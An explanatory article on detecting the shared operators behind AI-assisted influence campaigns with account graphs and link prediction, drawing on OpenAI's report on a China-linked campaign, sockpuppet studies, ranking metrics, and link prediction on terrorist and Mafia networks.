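# Finding the operators behind AI-generated influence campaigns with link prediction on account graphs

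## Accounts, operators and the links between them

Link prediction methods estimate which connections are missing from a partly observed network. Biologists use them to choose which protein interactions to test in the laboratory, social media companies use them to suggest friends, and researchers have tried them on terrorist cells and criminal groups. Investigators of covert social media campaigns face a related problem. One organisation runs many seemingly unconnected accounts under false identities, and the investigators want to know which accounts belong together. With generative AI, the organisation can give every account its own wording.

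In June 2026 OpenAI exposed a campaign of this kind. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that the company banned and named "Data Center Bandwagon". The users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for short English comments, in the voice of ordinary Americans, blaming data centres and AI for rising household electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips, based on reporting from a genuine regional newspaper, about a grid operator's capacity auction, in which power suppliers sell a promise to be available later. X accounts then posted the comments and pictures under hashtags such as #capacityauction and #datacenters, next to links to real news stories. To reach overseas Chinese, the users posed as immigrants, students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the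 United States, and asked for insults against the dissident Li Ying, which the model refused to write.

OpenAI could read the prompts and the work reports that the users had asked ChatGPT to polish. From these it concluded that the users probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. One report, about Facebook, described a plan to build believable daily-life identities, have the accounts interact so the support looked organic, keep backup accounts, and separate the accounts' activity so the platform would not notice the coordination.

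An outsider could not have seen any of that. On X, they could have seen cartoons, hashtags, news links and posting times, in a debate where many real Americans already had the same worry. OpenAI did not say how many accounts there were.

More public evidence is available for a sister campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", which criticised American trade policy. OpenAI had separately noticed X accounts falsely complaining that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. These accounts do not appear to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company could not connect them to the campaign through its own logs. But they reposted and amplified the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. All the accounts quoting that post dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI used this publicly visible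 evidence to judge that the two groups were probably part of one operation.

Neither campaign found much of an audience, which seems to be common. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

### Personas, operators and graphs

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. The content need not be false. The "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts linked to accurate news but misrepresented who was speaking. For this reason, *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) treats concealment as a separate test. Parody and openly partisan campaigning can also distort a debate, but readers can see who is doing it. The field uses its terms loosely, and *Beyond Content* (2026)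 points out that labels such as "bot" or "coordinated inauthentic behavior" do not match the problems researchers actually work on, which are describing campaigns, finding coordinated groups and detecting individual accounts.

The operator is the person, team or organisation that controls a set of accounts. A persona is the invented identity that an account presents. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes a case in which one operator ran two opposed personas. On 21 May 2016, protesters and counterprotesters faced each other outside an Islamic centre in Houston. One side had answered a call from the Facebook page "Heart of Texas", and the other a call from the page "United Muslims of America". The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation in St Petersburg, ran both pages. Agreement between accounts is therefore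 a poor guide to whether they share an operator, especially since unrelated accounts may post identical complaints about a topic such as electricity prices.

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of nodes together with a set of ties that join pairs of them. In an account graph the nodes are accounts. The ties can record two quite different things:

- An interaction tie means that one account followed, mentioned, replied to or reshared another. The reposts of "Tech and Tariffs" accounts are interaction ties.
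- A co-action tie means that two accounts did the same thing, whether or not they ever touched. Two accounts that quote the same stranger's post within a few hours have a co-action tie.

The investigator is looking for a third kind of tie, the common-operator tie, which links two accounts controlled by the same operator. No platform displays this tie, and the operator usually has no node in the graph. Interaction and co-action ties are only evidence for it, and sometimes weak evidence. One "Tech and Tariffs" account shared images of the Philippine president that accounts from an earlier Chinese campaign had also posted, but OpenAI declined to treat that overlap as proof that the two operations were connected. Malkamäki and colleagues add that many accounts can converge on a topic without any plan, for instance after a news event, so they would infer intent from accumulated evidence and never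 from a single indicator.

### Three things an investigator may want to know

The classical link prediction problem is to find a missing tie between two known accounts. *Link Prediction in Complex Networks* (Lü and Zhou, 2010) states it for a graph in which some true links are absent from the data. The method scores every unlinked pair of nodes, and a higher score means that a link is more likely to exist. The simplest score counts shared neighbours. For example, two scientists with many co-authors in common will probably write together at some point. *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (Yang, Lichtenwalter and Chawla, 2015) distinguishes existing links that went unrecorded from links that will form later. Researchers commonly test a method by hiding some of the known links and seeing how high it ranks them.

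Link prediction is uneven even at finding missing links. Kalyani, Mathi and Sett (2025) explain in *Evaluating link prediction* that the neighbour-counting scores apply only to pairs with at least one common neighbour. In *Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction*, Bi, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran eight algorithms on 45 real networks and found that hidden links between well-connected nodes were easier to recover than links between nodes with few ties. Links between new accounts with no followers are therefore among the harder ones to recover.

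The larger problem is that the method predicts whether two accounts will interact, not whether they share an operator. Correctly predicting that account A will reply to account B does not show that the same operator runs both, because strangers often reply to each other. An operator who follows the Facebook plan above will also deliberately keep some accounts from interacting, so even a perfect predictor of interactions would find no link between them.

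In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) studied shared operators on a small scale, in nine discussion communities that used the commenting service Disqus. They defined a sockpuppet as an account whose owner controls at least one other account, and called the owner the puppetmaster. Disqus gave them an anonymised IP address for each post, which identifies the internet connection used. They paired two accounts when both had posted from the same address, in the same discussion, within 15 minutes, in at least three discussions. This rule identified 3,656 sockpuppets among about 2.9 million users, in 1,623 groups that mostly contained just two accounts. Outsiders cannot apply the rule because they do not see IP addresses.

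*Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) narrows the definition to accounts that one person runs at the same time, which excludes a banned user's replacement account. The broader definition is more useful for influence operations, because an operator who replaces suspended accounts is still the same operator.

Sharing an operator is transitive, unlike friendship. If accounts A and B share an operator, and B and C share an operator, then A and C do as well, so long as each account has only one. The true ties therefore form groups in which every account is tied to every other, and a method that scores pairs one at a time still has to turn its scores into such groups. It also has to tell operators apart, which is harder than distinguishing their accounts from ordinary ones. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the rhythm of posts, replies and reposts in four state-linked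 operations on Twitter. The models separated every operation from ordinary accounts almost perfectly, but a model trained on one operation did not consistently rank that operation's accounts above those of the others.

Determining whether there is an operator who appears nowhere in the data is called node discovery. *Node discovery problem for a social network* (Maeno, 2007) describes the problem using surveillance logs. Each log lists the people who took part in a joint activity, such as a conference call, but covert people never appear in the lists. Solving the problem means identifying the logs from which someone is missing.

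Maeno and Ohsawa (2007), in *Analyzing covert social network foundation behind terrorism disaster*, illustrate the method with eight people and five email discussions. Two groups of four talk mostly among themselves, but one discussion brings together a member of each group. A possible explanation is an organiser who telephoned both and never used email. The method marks where such a person might be, but they write that identifying that person takes an expert investigator's knowledge.

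An operator of fake accounts acts through every account in the set and can leave traces in all of them. This helps the investigator, who would have less to examine with Maeno's covert organiser, a single participant visible only as a gap between groups. Even if the graph shows that 50 accounts have a common controller, linking them to a named company or agency still requires evidence from outside the graph, such as the users' work reports that OpenAI had.

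Classical link prediction finds missing ties between accounts. Investigating an influence campaign mostly requires identifying shared and unseen operators, and a method that predicts missing ties well will not necessarily do this well.

### How to score a ranked list

Most of these methods rank pairs or accounts from most to least suspicious. For example, a method might rank ten pairs, two of which actually share an operator, and place those two second and fourth.

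The base rate is the share of all candidate pairs that are truly positive, here two in ten, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are correct, and recall is the share of truly positive pairs that the method flags. An investigator who flags the top four pairs gets 50% precision and 100% recall. Flagging only the top three gives 33% precision and 50% recall.

Unlike those two figures, ROC-AUC does not depend on where the investigator stops. It is the probability that the method scores a random true item above a random false one, so guessing would achieve 0.5. Two true and eight false pairs make 16 comparisons. The true pair in second place ranks above seven of the eight false ones, and the true pair in fourth place ranks above six, so ROC-AUC is 13/16, or 0.81. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each place where a true item appears. Here the precision is 1/2 at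 second place and 2/4 at fourth, so average precision is 0.50.

If false pairs become a hundred times as common and the method stays just as good, each false pair in the list is replaced by a hundred, and the two true pairs fall to places 101 and 202.

| | 10 pairs | 802 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 0.25% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average precision | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Precision when recall reaches 100% | 50% | 1% |

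ROC-AUC is unchanged, but the list has become nearly useless to someone who must check it by hand. Kalyani and colleagues warn that ROC-AUC can overstate performance for this reason, and Yang and colleagues recommend precision and recall instead.

Average precision is more reliable only if the test includes all the false pairs. Mattos, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-Enhanced Similarity Ranking for Sparse Link Prediction*, object to the common practice of testing on equal numbers of true and false pairs. In their example network of 10,000 nodes in ten dense blocks, a classifier that guesses at random has a precision of 50% on the balanced test but under 22% on the full set of pairs.

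Kumar and colleagues reported a ROC-AUC of 0.90 for telling sockpuppet pairs from pairs of ordinary users, and 0.68 for deciding whether a single account was a sockpuppet. The 0.90 calls for some caution for two reasons besides the base rate. The comparison was with ordinary users, so it does not measure how well the method would separate the accounts of two rival puppetmasters. The labelling rule also required joint activity in the same discussions, which favours any predictor based on joint activity.

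### An invented platform with four operators

Finding pairs of accounts that share an operator is much harder on a real platform than in a list of 802 pairs. A platform with 100,000 accounts has 100,000 × 99,999 / 2, or about 5.0 billion, possible pairs. If four operators run 50 accounts each and the remaining 99,800 accounts belong to separate people, each operator's accounts form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, so 4,900 pairs share an operator. The base rate is then roughly one in a million, or 0.0001%. By comparison, links make up less than 0.2% of pairs in the two citation networks that Mattos and colleagues cite as examples of sparse data.

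Suppose a detector catches 90% of the account pairs that share an operator and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. Its ROC-AUC would be around 0.95 or better, but it would flag about 5 million false pairs along with 4,410 true ones, so only about one flagged pair in 1,100 would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, it could wrongly flag only about one unrelated pair in 1.1 million.

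Screening for suspicious accounts before looking for pairs greatly raises the share of pairs that have a common operator. The operators' accounts are 200 in 100,000, a base rate of 0.2%. A detector with the same error rates would flag 180 of them and about 100 innocent accounts, for a precision of 64%. The flags don't show which operator runs which account, or even that there are four operators. But the 280 flagged accounts form only 39,060 pairs, and if they include 45 accounts from each operator, 3,960 of those pairs share an operator. That is about one pair in ten, compared with one in a million among all the accounts.

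The shortcut loses 940 of the 4,900 common-operator ties, because those ties involve the 20 accounts that the filter missed. It also depends on a good detector of single accounts, and in Kumar's experiments judging accounts one at a time was the much harder of the two tasks.

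## Link prediction on terrorist and criminal networks

Most of the evidence that link prediction works on hidden groups comes from terrorist cells and criminal organisations. The task there is simpler than finding shared operators on a platform, because investigators already have a list of suspects and lack records that some of them met, spoke or worked together. The same methods reach a ROC-AUC above 0.9 on some of these networks but do little better than chance on others, and the reasons for this difference matter when applying them to social media accounts.

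### Scoring pairs by their contacts

The simplest scores use only each person's recorded contacts. Write Γ(i) for the set of people tied to person i, and k(i) for the size of that set, which network researchers call the degree of i. In this notation, the count of shared contacts, or common-neighbours score, is

CN(i, j) = |Γ(i) ∩ Γ(j)|

This treats all shared contacts alike. But two suspects who both know a lawyer with 200 clients have less reason to know each other than two who share a friend with few other friends. The Adamic-Adar score therefore gives each shared contact z a weight that falls as z's degree rises:

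AA(i, j) = sum of 1 / ln k(z) over all shared contacts z

Suppose two suspects share three contacts, who have 2, 4 and 10 ties. Their Adamic-Adar score is 1/ln 2 + 1/ln 4 + 1/ln 10 = 1.44 + 0.72 + 0.43, or about 2.6. If all three contacts had 10 ties, the score would be only 1.3, although the common-neighbours score is 3 in both cases.

The resource allocation score uses 1/k(z) instead, which gives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/10 = 0.85 for the same pair. A contact with two ties counts five times as much as a contact with ten, compared with 3.3 times under Adamic-Adar. This difference in weighting had a large effect in one mafia case described below.

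Some scores do not need a shared contact at all. The degree product, also called preferential attachment, multiplies k(i) by k(j), on the theory that busy people tend to deal with each other. The Katz score adds up all the routes through the network from i to j and discounts them by a factor α for every step:

Katz(i, j) = α·w₁ + α²·w₂ + α³·w₃ + …

Here wₙ is the number of routes with n steps. With α = 0.1, an unlinked pair with two two-step routes and five three-step routes scores 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.025, plus a little more for any longer routes.

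### Fitting a model to the whole network

In *Hierarchical structure and the prediction of missing links in networks*, Clauset, Moore and Newman (2008) assume that a network divides into groups, which divide into smaller groups, and so on down to individuals. They represent this as a tree with people at the bottom. Each branching point has a probability, and the probability that two people have a tie is the one at the lowest branching point that joins them.

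For any given tree, the best value of p(r) is easy to find. It is the share of possible ties between the two sides of the branching point that actually appear in the data. If there are L people on one side, R on the other and E ties between them, then p(r) = E/(L × R). The likelihood of the tree, meaning the probability that it would generate the observed network, is the product over all branching points of

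p(r)^E × (1 − p(r))^(L×R − E)

For example, six people might form two triangles joined by a single tie. If a tree separates the triangles at the top, one of the nine possible ties across that split exists, so p = 1/9 there. Every possible tie inside the triangles exists, so the other branching points have p = 1 and do not lower the likelihood. The tree's likelihood is therefore (1/9) × (8/9)^8, or about 0.043. Clauset and colleagues compare this with a tree that divides the same people badly, which has a likelihood of about 0.0017.

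Many different trees usually fit a real network about equally well, so relying on one would be risky. The algorithm instead samples many trees by repeatedly rearranging branches. It always accepts a rearrangement that fits at least as well, and accepts a worse one with a probability equal to the new tree's likelihood divided by the current tree's. It then averages the probability of a tie for each unlinked pair across the sampled trees and ranks the pairs by that average.

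The hierarchical model can represent groups whose members rarely link to each other. In a food web, two predators may eat the same prey but never eat one another, so a score based on shared neighbours would wrongly predict a link between them. The model's tree can represent the rarity of links within this group. Accounts that an operator keeps apart could form a similar pattern. The drawback is computing time. Lü and Zhou report that the model cannot handle tens of thousands of nodes on an advanced desktop computer, whereas scores based on nearby contacts can handle tens of millions.

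An exponential random graph model, or ERGM, assigns a probability to every possible network among the same people. It uses a few counts, such as the number of ties and the number of triangles:

P(G) = exp(θ₁s₁(G) + θ₂s₂(G) + …) / κ

The s terms are the counts, the θ terms are weights that the analyst estimates from the data, and κ makes the probabilities add up to one. To score a possible tie, the analyst works out how adding it would change the counts. If the weights are −3 for each tie and +1 for each triangle, a tie that completes no triangle has log-odds of −3, or a probability of about 5%. A tie that completes two triangles has log-odds of −3 + 2 = −1, or about 27%. Practical versions usually give each additional triangle on the same tie a smaller weight.

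Investigators may also be more interested in a cell of four or five people than in a pair. Group prediction, which researchers call hyperlink prediction, scores whole sets of people. Boudourides (2026), in *Missing Links in Public Email and Covert Networks*, compares two ways of doing this. The simpler one averages the pair scores within the group, so a candidate group of four gets the mean of its six pair scores. The other uses a neural network called CHESHIRE. It starts with a list of known groups and their members, represents each person as a set of numbers, adjusts those numbers based on the other members of the candidate group, and combines them into a single score.

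### Hiding known ties and recovering them

Researchers rarely know which ties are missing from a covert network, so they usually run a masking test, in which they hide some known ties and check whether a method can recover them.

Clauset and colleagues ran this test on a map of associations between terrorists that the network analyst Valdis Krebs published in 2002, along with a food web and a metabolic network. With half the ties hidden, the pair that their hierarchical model ranked first was about ten times as likely to be connected as a random unlinked pair. With only a few ties missing, it was up to 200 times as likely. They caution that a measure based on the top-ranked pair rewards easy predictions, such as a tie between two very well-connected people. Simple scores also did well on the terrorist network, where people who shared contacts tended to know each other. However, Lü and Zhou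 note that the hierarchical model had a higher ROC-AUC than common neighbours.

These methods can predict links only if the network has some structure. When Clauset and colleagues placed ties purely at random, no method beat chance. On artificial networks with a few very well-connected nodes and no other structure, the degree product worked quite well, but the hierarchical model did badly.

In a study published in May 2026, Boudourides applied the test to five terrorist cells and a London gang, with networks of 9 to 50 people. He listed each network's ties and cliques (groups of three or more people who all have ties to each other). He then hid a random 30% of the list and removed the pairwise ties that would have revealed the hidden cliques. The methods had to distinguish the hidden items from random sets of people of similar size. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over ten rounds.

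| Network | People | Ties | Triangles | Common neighbours, pairs | Adamic-Adar, pairs | ERGM | Averaged Adamic-Adar, groups | CHESHIRE, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bali bombing 2005 | 9 | 15 | 11 | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.841 | 0.682 | 0.818 |
| Australian embassy bombing 2004 | 10 | 15 | 8 | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.859 | 0.688 | 0.786 |
| Hamburg cell (9/11) | 12 | 23 | 23 | 0.882 | 0.892 | 0.854 | 0.714 | 0.848 |
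| Christmas Eve bombings 2000 | 14 | 16 | 5 | 0.572 | 0.578 | 0.675 | 0.609 | 0.653 |
| Bali bombing 2002 | 15 | 24 | 22 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.917 | 0.704 | 0.801 |
| London gang 2005–2009 | 50 | 85 | 46 | 0.658 | 0.693 | 0.726 | 0.627 | 0.686 |

Adamic-Adar did best on the three networks with the most triangles per tie. The network behind the Christmas Eve bombings has only five triangles among 16 ties, so two of its members could easily share a contact without knowing each other. Adamic-Adar scored 0.578 on that network, barely better than chance.

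The ERGM beat Adamic-Adar on four of the six networks, but these networks are so small that the results vary greatly from round to round. On the 2005 Bali network, the ERGM's standard deviation was 0.225. The ERGM also did poorly on a much larger email network of 986 people, where it scored 0.525, compared with 0.936 for Adamic-Adar. Boudourides attributes this to the quick approximation he used to fit the model, which becomes unreliable on large, sparse networks.

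CHESHIRE predicted groups better than averaged pair scores in all six cases, by 0.04 to 0.14. Its scores are mostly lower than the Adamic-Adar scores for pairs, but the tasks differ, so this does not mean that it is a worse method. The groups in the test are cliques that Boudourides derived from the ties, so they may not be cells that ever met or acted as a unit.

The high scores also come from very small networks. The nine people in the 2005 Bali network form 36 pairs, 15 of which have a tie, so a pair picked at random would have a tie 42% of the time, compared with 7% in the London gang. Boudourides also warns that his tests assume investigators know everyone in the network. Link prediction cannot find ties to a member whom nobody recorded.

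Masking tests are also limited because they hide only ties that investigators found, which may differ from the ties they missed. And they count a pair with no recorded tie as a negative, even if the two people knew each other.

### Checking predictions against court papers

Berlusconi, Calderoni and colleagues (2016), in *Link Prediction in Criminal Networks*, tried to predict ties that the police had actually missed. They used records from Operation Oversize, an Italian investigation of drug traffickers that ran from 2000 to 2006. Most of the targets were affiliated with the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. The wiretap records contained 182 people and 247 ties. The arrest warrant retained 189 of those ties, and the final judgment contained 113.

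The ties that the police left out of the arrest warrant as unimportant tended to connect people with few contacts in common, an average of 0.40 compared with 0.79 for all the wiretap ties. From this, the researchers inferred that a pair with many shared contacts but no recorded call might have an important tie that the police had overlooked. Of the 16,224 pairs without a recorded call, 17 shared at least three contacts.

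They then went back to the court documents and found support for 16 of the 17. In one case, one suspect had told a third person on the phone about the other's arrest, which suggests the two knew each other. In other cases the evidence was mainly circumstantial. Three retailers bought cocaine from the same wholesalers in the same province, and the boss's son probably knew one of the group's main dealers. Such reasoning could make many pairs in a trafficking ring look connected, especially to researchers who already know which pairs the method has picked.

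However, the team also checked the top 17 pairs from the resource allocation score. Five were the same as before, and the documents offered no strong evidence for the other 12. This suggests that the researchers did not simply find support for whatever they looked up. The Katz score with a moderate discount produced four new pairs, and the documents did support those.

Resource allocation may have failed because it gives a high score to two people who share a contact with almost no other ties. In a criminal group, that contact may be a broker between two otherwise separate parts of the organisation. A broker makes direct contact unnecessary, so the two people may never meet. Berlusconi and colleagues found that the pairs picked only by common neighbours were in densely connected parts of the network, while those picked only by resource allocation were not.

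The study covers only one case, and it cannot measure recall because nobody knows how many real ties the wiretaps missed. The common-neighbours score seems to have worked well for choosing 17 pairs for a detective to look into.

### Meetings and phone calls in the Sicilian Mafia

The same link prediction score can work on one record of a group and fail on another. In *Robust Link Prediction in Criminal Networks*, Calderoni, Catanese and colleagues (2020) studied Operation Montagna, which investigated two Sicilian Mafia clans until 2007. They used a court order to build a network of meetings, with 101 people and 256 ties, and a network of phone calls, with 100 people and 124 ties. Only 47 people appeared in both.

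The researchers divided the data into ten parts, hid each part in turn and repeated the whole procedure 50 times. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals for the ROC-AUC.

| Score | Meetings | Phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 0.938–0.953 | 0.595–0.634 |
| Adamic-Adar | 0.939–0.957 | 0.602–0.643 |
| Katz (α = 0.3) | 0.950–0.965 | 0.711–0.772 |
| Degree product | 0.754–0.789 | 0.872–0.913 |

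The average clustering coefficient helps to explain the reversal. It is the share of pairs of a person's contacts who are also tied to each other, averaged over everyone in the network. It was 0.656 in the meeting network, where two people with a contact in common had usually met each other, but only 0.105 in the phone network. Calls ran largely through a few busy people, which would explain why the degree product did so well.

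Part of the gap may also come from how meetings are recorded. If five people attend a meeting and the researcher ties each of them to all the others, the meeting creates ten ties and ten triangles. A test that hides one of those ties leaves the other nine in place, which makes the hidden tie very easy to recover. A phone call between two people creates only one tie, so hiding it leaves no other ties from the same event. Boudourides removed the evidence that went with each hidden group partly to keep his comparison fair.

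Even when a score had a high ROC-AUC, an investigator would still have had to choose a sensible cut-off to use it. Calderoni and colleagues predicted a tie wherever a score exceeded half of its possible range. For the scores based on nearby contacts, this rule rejected almost every pair, including nearly all the real ties, although the scores ranked the pairs well.

In a second experiment, the team added hypothetical missing ties to the meeting network and measured how much the Katz scores changed. Adding ties between people with shared contacts changed the scores less than adding ties at random. In one setting, adding 5% of the candidate pairs at random produced a change about as large as the original scores. Predictions from an incomplete network are therefore fairly stable if the missing ties follow the same pattern as the recorded ones, but much less stable otherwise.

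### A network of 1.4 million people and organisations

Almost all covert networks in the literature are small. The main exception is the network in *Structural Analysis of Criminal Network and Predicting Hidden Links using Machine Learning* (Budur, Lee and Kong, 2015), which has 1,428,002 people and organisations and 3,811,872 ties. It comes from an anonymised worldwide dataset that includes entries from public sanctions lists. A tie can mean involvement in the same crime, a commercial relationship or membership of the same organisation.

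For each pair, they gave several of the scores described above to a gradient boosting model, which builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. The degree product was the most useful single input. Combined with one measure based on shared contacts, it gave a ROC-AUC of 0.968, and further inputs added little.

This figure is impressive for such a large network, but the test contained equal numbers of tied and untied pairs, whereas only about one pair in 270,000 in the full dataset has a tie. The importance of the degree product suggests that the model mostly relied on the tendency of well-connected entities to have ties to each other, which is of limited help with someone who has taken care to have few recorded ties. The network also consists of 160,840 separate pieces, and people in different pieces cannot share a contact.

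Budur and colleagues also removed between 5% and 50% of the ties and tested whether their model could find them. To their surprise, it ranked the hidden ties better when they had removed more. They suggest that the model trained on the fuller network had overfitted to the remaining ties. Clauset and colleagues found the more expected pattern, in which predictions improve as more of the network is known. The odd result in the larger study, by Budur and colleagues, is a reason not to rely too heavily on its main reported figure.

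### When people hide their ties on purpose

Most of these tests hide ties at random, but criminals choose which ties to hide. If a researcher randomly removes 30% of the ties in a network, someone with ten contacts will keep about seven, which provide plenty of shared contacts for recovering the rest. A careful boss might conceal all ten, which would make every common-neighbours score involving him zero, however important he is.

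The ties most worth finding may be the most likely to be missing from the data. Berlusconi and colleagues describe criminals who change phones and SIM cards frequently and keep special lines for high-ranking members, and bosses who avoid direct involvement in crimes.

Januar, Gallagher and Koskinen (2025), in *In the Shadow of Silence*, propose to model the gaps in network data. Alongside the usual table of who has a tie to whom, they keep a second table of the same size that records whether anyone observed each pair. An entry in the first table can then be "tie", "no tie" or "unknown". Analysts often skip this step and enter unknown pairs as "no tie", and some standard software does so automatically. Januar et al. point out that this is a strong assumption about the data, though it looks like a harmless default.

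In one of the simpler models they discuss, each person i has a number β(i) that measures how hard their ties are to observe. The probability that the tie between i and j is unobserved is

exp(β(i) + β(j)) / (1 + exp(β(i) + β(j)))

If evasive people have β = 1.5 and careless people have β = −1.5, investigators will miss 95% of the ties between two evasive people, 50% between an evasive and a careless person, and 5% between two careless people. A masking test that removes the same share of ties from every group does not reproduce these differences.

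Januar and colleagues argue that even this model is too simple, because gaps come in clusters. A suspect who successfully hides one relationship is likely to hide others. Investigators also have limited time and concentrate on the people they already consider important, which is known as a spotlight effect. If they ignore someone at the start, they may never learn who that person's friends are or whether those friends know each other. To capture these clusters, Januar and colleagues apply an ERGM to the table of gaps instead of the table of ties. The model can then assign a higher probability to a gap when the same person has other gaps, or when it would complete a triangle of gaps.

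Researchers tested different patterns of missing data on six real covert networks. The observed statistics could differ drastically depending on how the missing data related to the true network. Specifying the model better made it easier to fit but did not noticeably reduce the bias in its estimates. An analyst who does not know why data are missing therefore may not be able to correct the bias with a more sophisticated model. The researchers do not claim to know which patterns occur in real investigations, and say that finding out would require more ethnographic work.

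Boudourides ran one test with non-random gaps, in which he preferentially hid groups containing well-connected people and scored the result with the ERGM. On the six covert networks, the ROC-AUC rose or fell by at most 0.07, which is small compared with the variation between rounds. This is mildly reassuring, but a well-connected person who loses some ties is still much easier to place in the network than one who has hidden them all.

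### Finding someone who is not on the list

Missing suspects distort a criminal network more than missing ties do. Ficara, Cavallaro and colleagues (2021), in *Criminal networks analysis in missing data scenarios through graph distances*, found that analysts could still understand a network well with 10% of its ties missing, but that missing just 2% of the suspects could lead to a significant misreading. De Moor, Vandeviver and Vander Beken (2020), in *Assessing the missing data problem in criminal network analysis*, studied offenders who were really missing from police data by combining that data with DNA traces from people the police had not identified. The combined networks were larger and had a different structure than those built from police data alone.

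Calderoni and colleagues are less worried about this because they think a long investigation is unlikely to overlook a central criminal. That may be true of the Mafia cases, where police listened to suspects for years, but it is less reassuring when one is looking for the hidden operator of fake accounts.

Node discovery is meant for such cases. It searches for records of joint activity from which someone is missing. Maeno describes two versions. The simpler one flags records that bring together members of separate groups. It worked moderately well on artificial networks if the analyst knew the number of groups in advance, but failed when the missing person was peripheral.

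The more elaborate version fits a model of how activities arise. Person j starts an activity with probability f(j), and each other person k joins with probability r(j, k). The algorithm adjusts these probabilities to make the observed records as likely as possible, then ranks the records by how improbable they remain. An improbable record is suspicious because an unseen organiser could have brought together people who had no apparent reason to act together.

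Maeno tested the method on a network of 107 members of the global jihadist movement, including Osama bin Laden and his eight direct contacts. He simulated activities in the network, deleted bin Laden from every record and ran the method. The record it ranked most suspicious listed exactly those eight contacts. An investigator who knew nothing about bin Laden would have had good reason to ask who connected them.

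The method missed two records, in each of which bin Laden had met one contact who had no other ties. After Maeno deleted bin Laden, each record contained only one name, which gave little indication that anyone was missing. The method could also miss operators who deal with each helper separately.

The main reason for caution is that the simulated records followed the same model that the method fits. In the simulation, whenever someone started an activity, all their contacts joined in. Real people miss meetings, turn up uninvited and meet for reasons unrelated to the conspiracy, and surveillance overlooks some participants. The test shows that the method can recover a hidden organiser when its assumptions hold, but it does not measure how quickly performance degrades when those assumptions fail.

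*Intuitive visualization of the intelligence for the run-down of terrorist wire-pullers* (Maeno and Ohsawa, 2008) gives a similar demonstration with the 19 hijackers of September 11 and 20 invented records of joint activity. The most suspicious record contained four men from the two planes that hit the World Trade Center. Maeno and Ohsawa drew an unnamed node next to these men, compared its position with Krebs's map of the hijackers' real associates, and identified it as an alleged al-Qaeda financial manager. They suggest that investigators could add this person to the data and repeat the search for the next one.

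### Why these networks are favourable cases

The good results depend on conditions that the police and the criminals create. Before anyone computes a score, investigators have narrowed millions of people down to a few dozen or a few hundred suspects. The court order in the Montagna case concerned 52 suspects, and the London gang had 50 members. With so few candidates, an analyst can read about every highly ranked pair, and even a mediocre ranking may save time.

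Members of these groups also have to contact one another, for example to deliver cocaine, collect money or pass on the boss's orders. They can use intermediaries and coded language, but cutting off contact altogether would stop the business. More secrecy therefore makes them less efficient, and a long enough investigation will catch some of the contact. Fake accounts do not need to contact one another, because one person can write instructions for all of them.

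Ties in terrorist and criminal networks are hard to form and tend to last. Many rest on kinship, years of acquaintance or shared criminal risk, so participants cannot easily replace them. Investigators also favour lasting ties when they decide which ties to keep in a case. In Operation Oversize, the ties that appeared in the wiretap records but not in the arrest warrant averaged 1.6 calls, compared with 4.0 for all ties. Pairs who spoke only once were likely to be dropped from the case, but none of the pairs who spoke most often were.

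Finally, common neighbours, Adamic-Adar and the triangle terms in an ERGM all assume that friends of friends tend to know each other. This held for the Hamburg cell and Mafia meetings, but much less well for Mafia phone calls and the Christmas Eve bombers, so prediction scores were lower for those two networks. An operator can break this pattern by not connecting accounts to each other, although accounts that repeatedly do the same things may still form dense groups in a graph of co-action ties.

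## Building a graph of accounts

Accounts that share an operator may behave alike even if they never follow, mention or answer each other, just as two newspapers can print the same story because both bought it from the same news agency. An investigator therefore has to decide what counts as a tie between accounts before running any link prediction method.

### Interaction ties and co-action ties

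*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) explains why a common operator should leave visible traces. Astroturfing is campaigning that imitates a grassroots movement. Its organiser has a political goal, but the workers who run the accounts mostly want their wages. Writing original posts for every persona takes effort, and the organiser cannot easily check how much each worker makes. Workers therefore copy text from one account to another, or use software that posts from several accounts at once. They also tend to post during office hours, when ordinary users are less active.

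Schoch and colleagues tested this on campaigns that Twitter had exposed by February 2021 and on an earlier one by the South Korean secret service. They compared three ties:

- Retweeting, where one account passes on another's post. This is an interaction tie.
- Co-tweeting, where two accounts post the same message within one minute.
- Co-retweeting, where two accounts retweet the same message within one minute of each other, and do so at least ten times.

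Retweet ties gave the most false positives because ordinary people also retweet posts they like. They also help little unless the investigator already knows some members of the campaign. In campaigns with more than 50,000 tweets, the two co-action ties caught an average of 74% of the accounts. In the Internet Research Agency's American campaign, they caught over 80% and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary American users who tweeted at similar rates.

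Twitter may have found these accounts by looking for similar patterns, which would make the method look better than it is. The South Korean case is a useful check because the account names came from the agents' laptops. A bigger concern today is that co-tweeting requires identical wording, which operators can easily avoid by using generative AI.

Co-action ties can also connect personas that pretend to be enemies. The Internet Research Agency's accounts included supposed Trump supporters and Black Lives Matter activists, yet they formed one large connected component in the co-action graph. For example, accounts posing as black gun owners and accounts posing as activists both used the hashtag #OscarsSoWhite. A few ties can join two large groups, so being connected is weak evidence on its own, but the connection might not have appeared in a graph of friendly replies.

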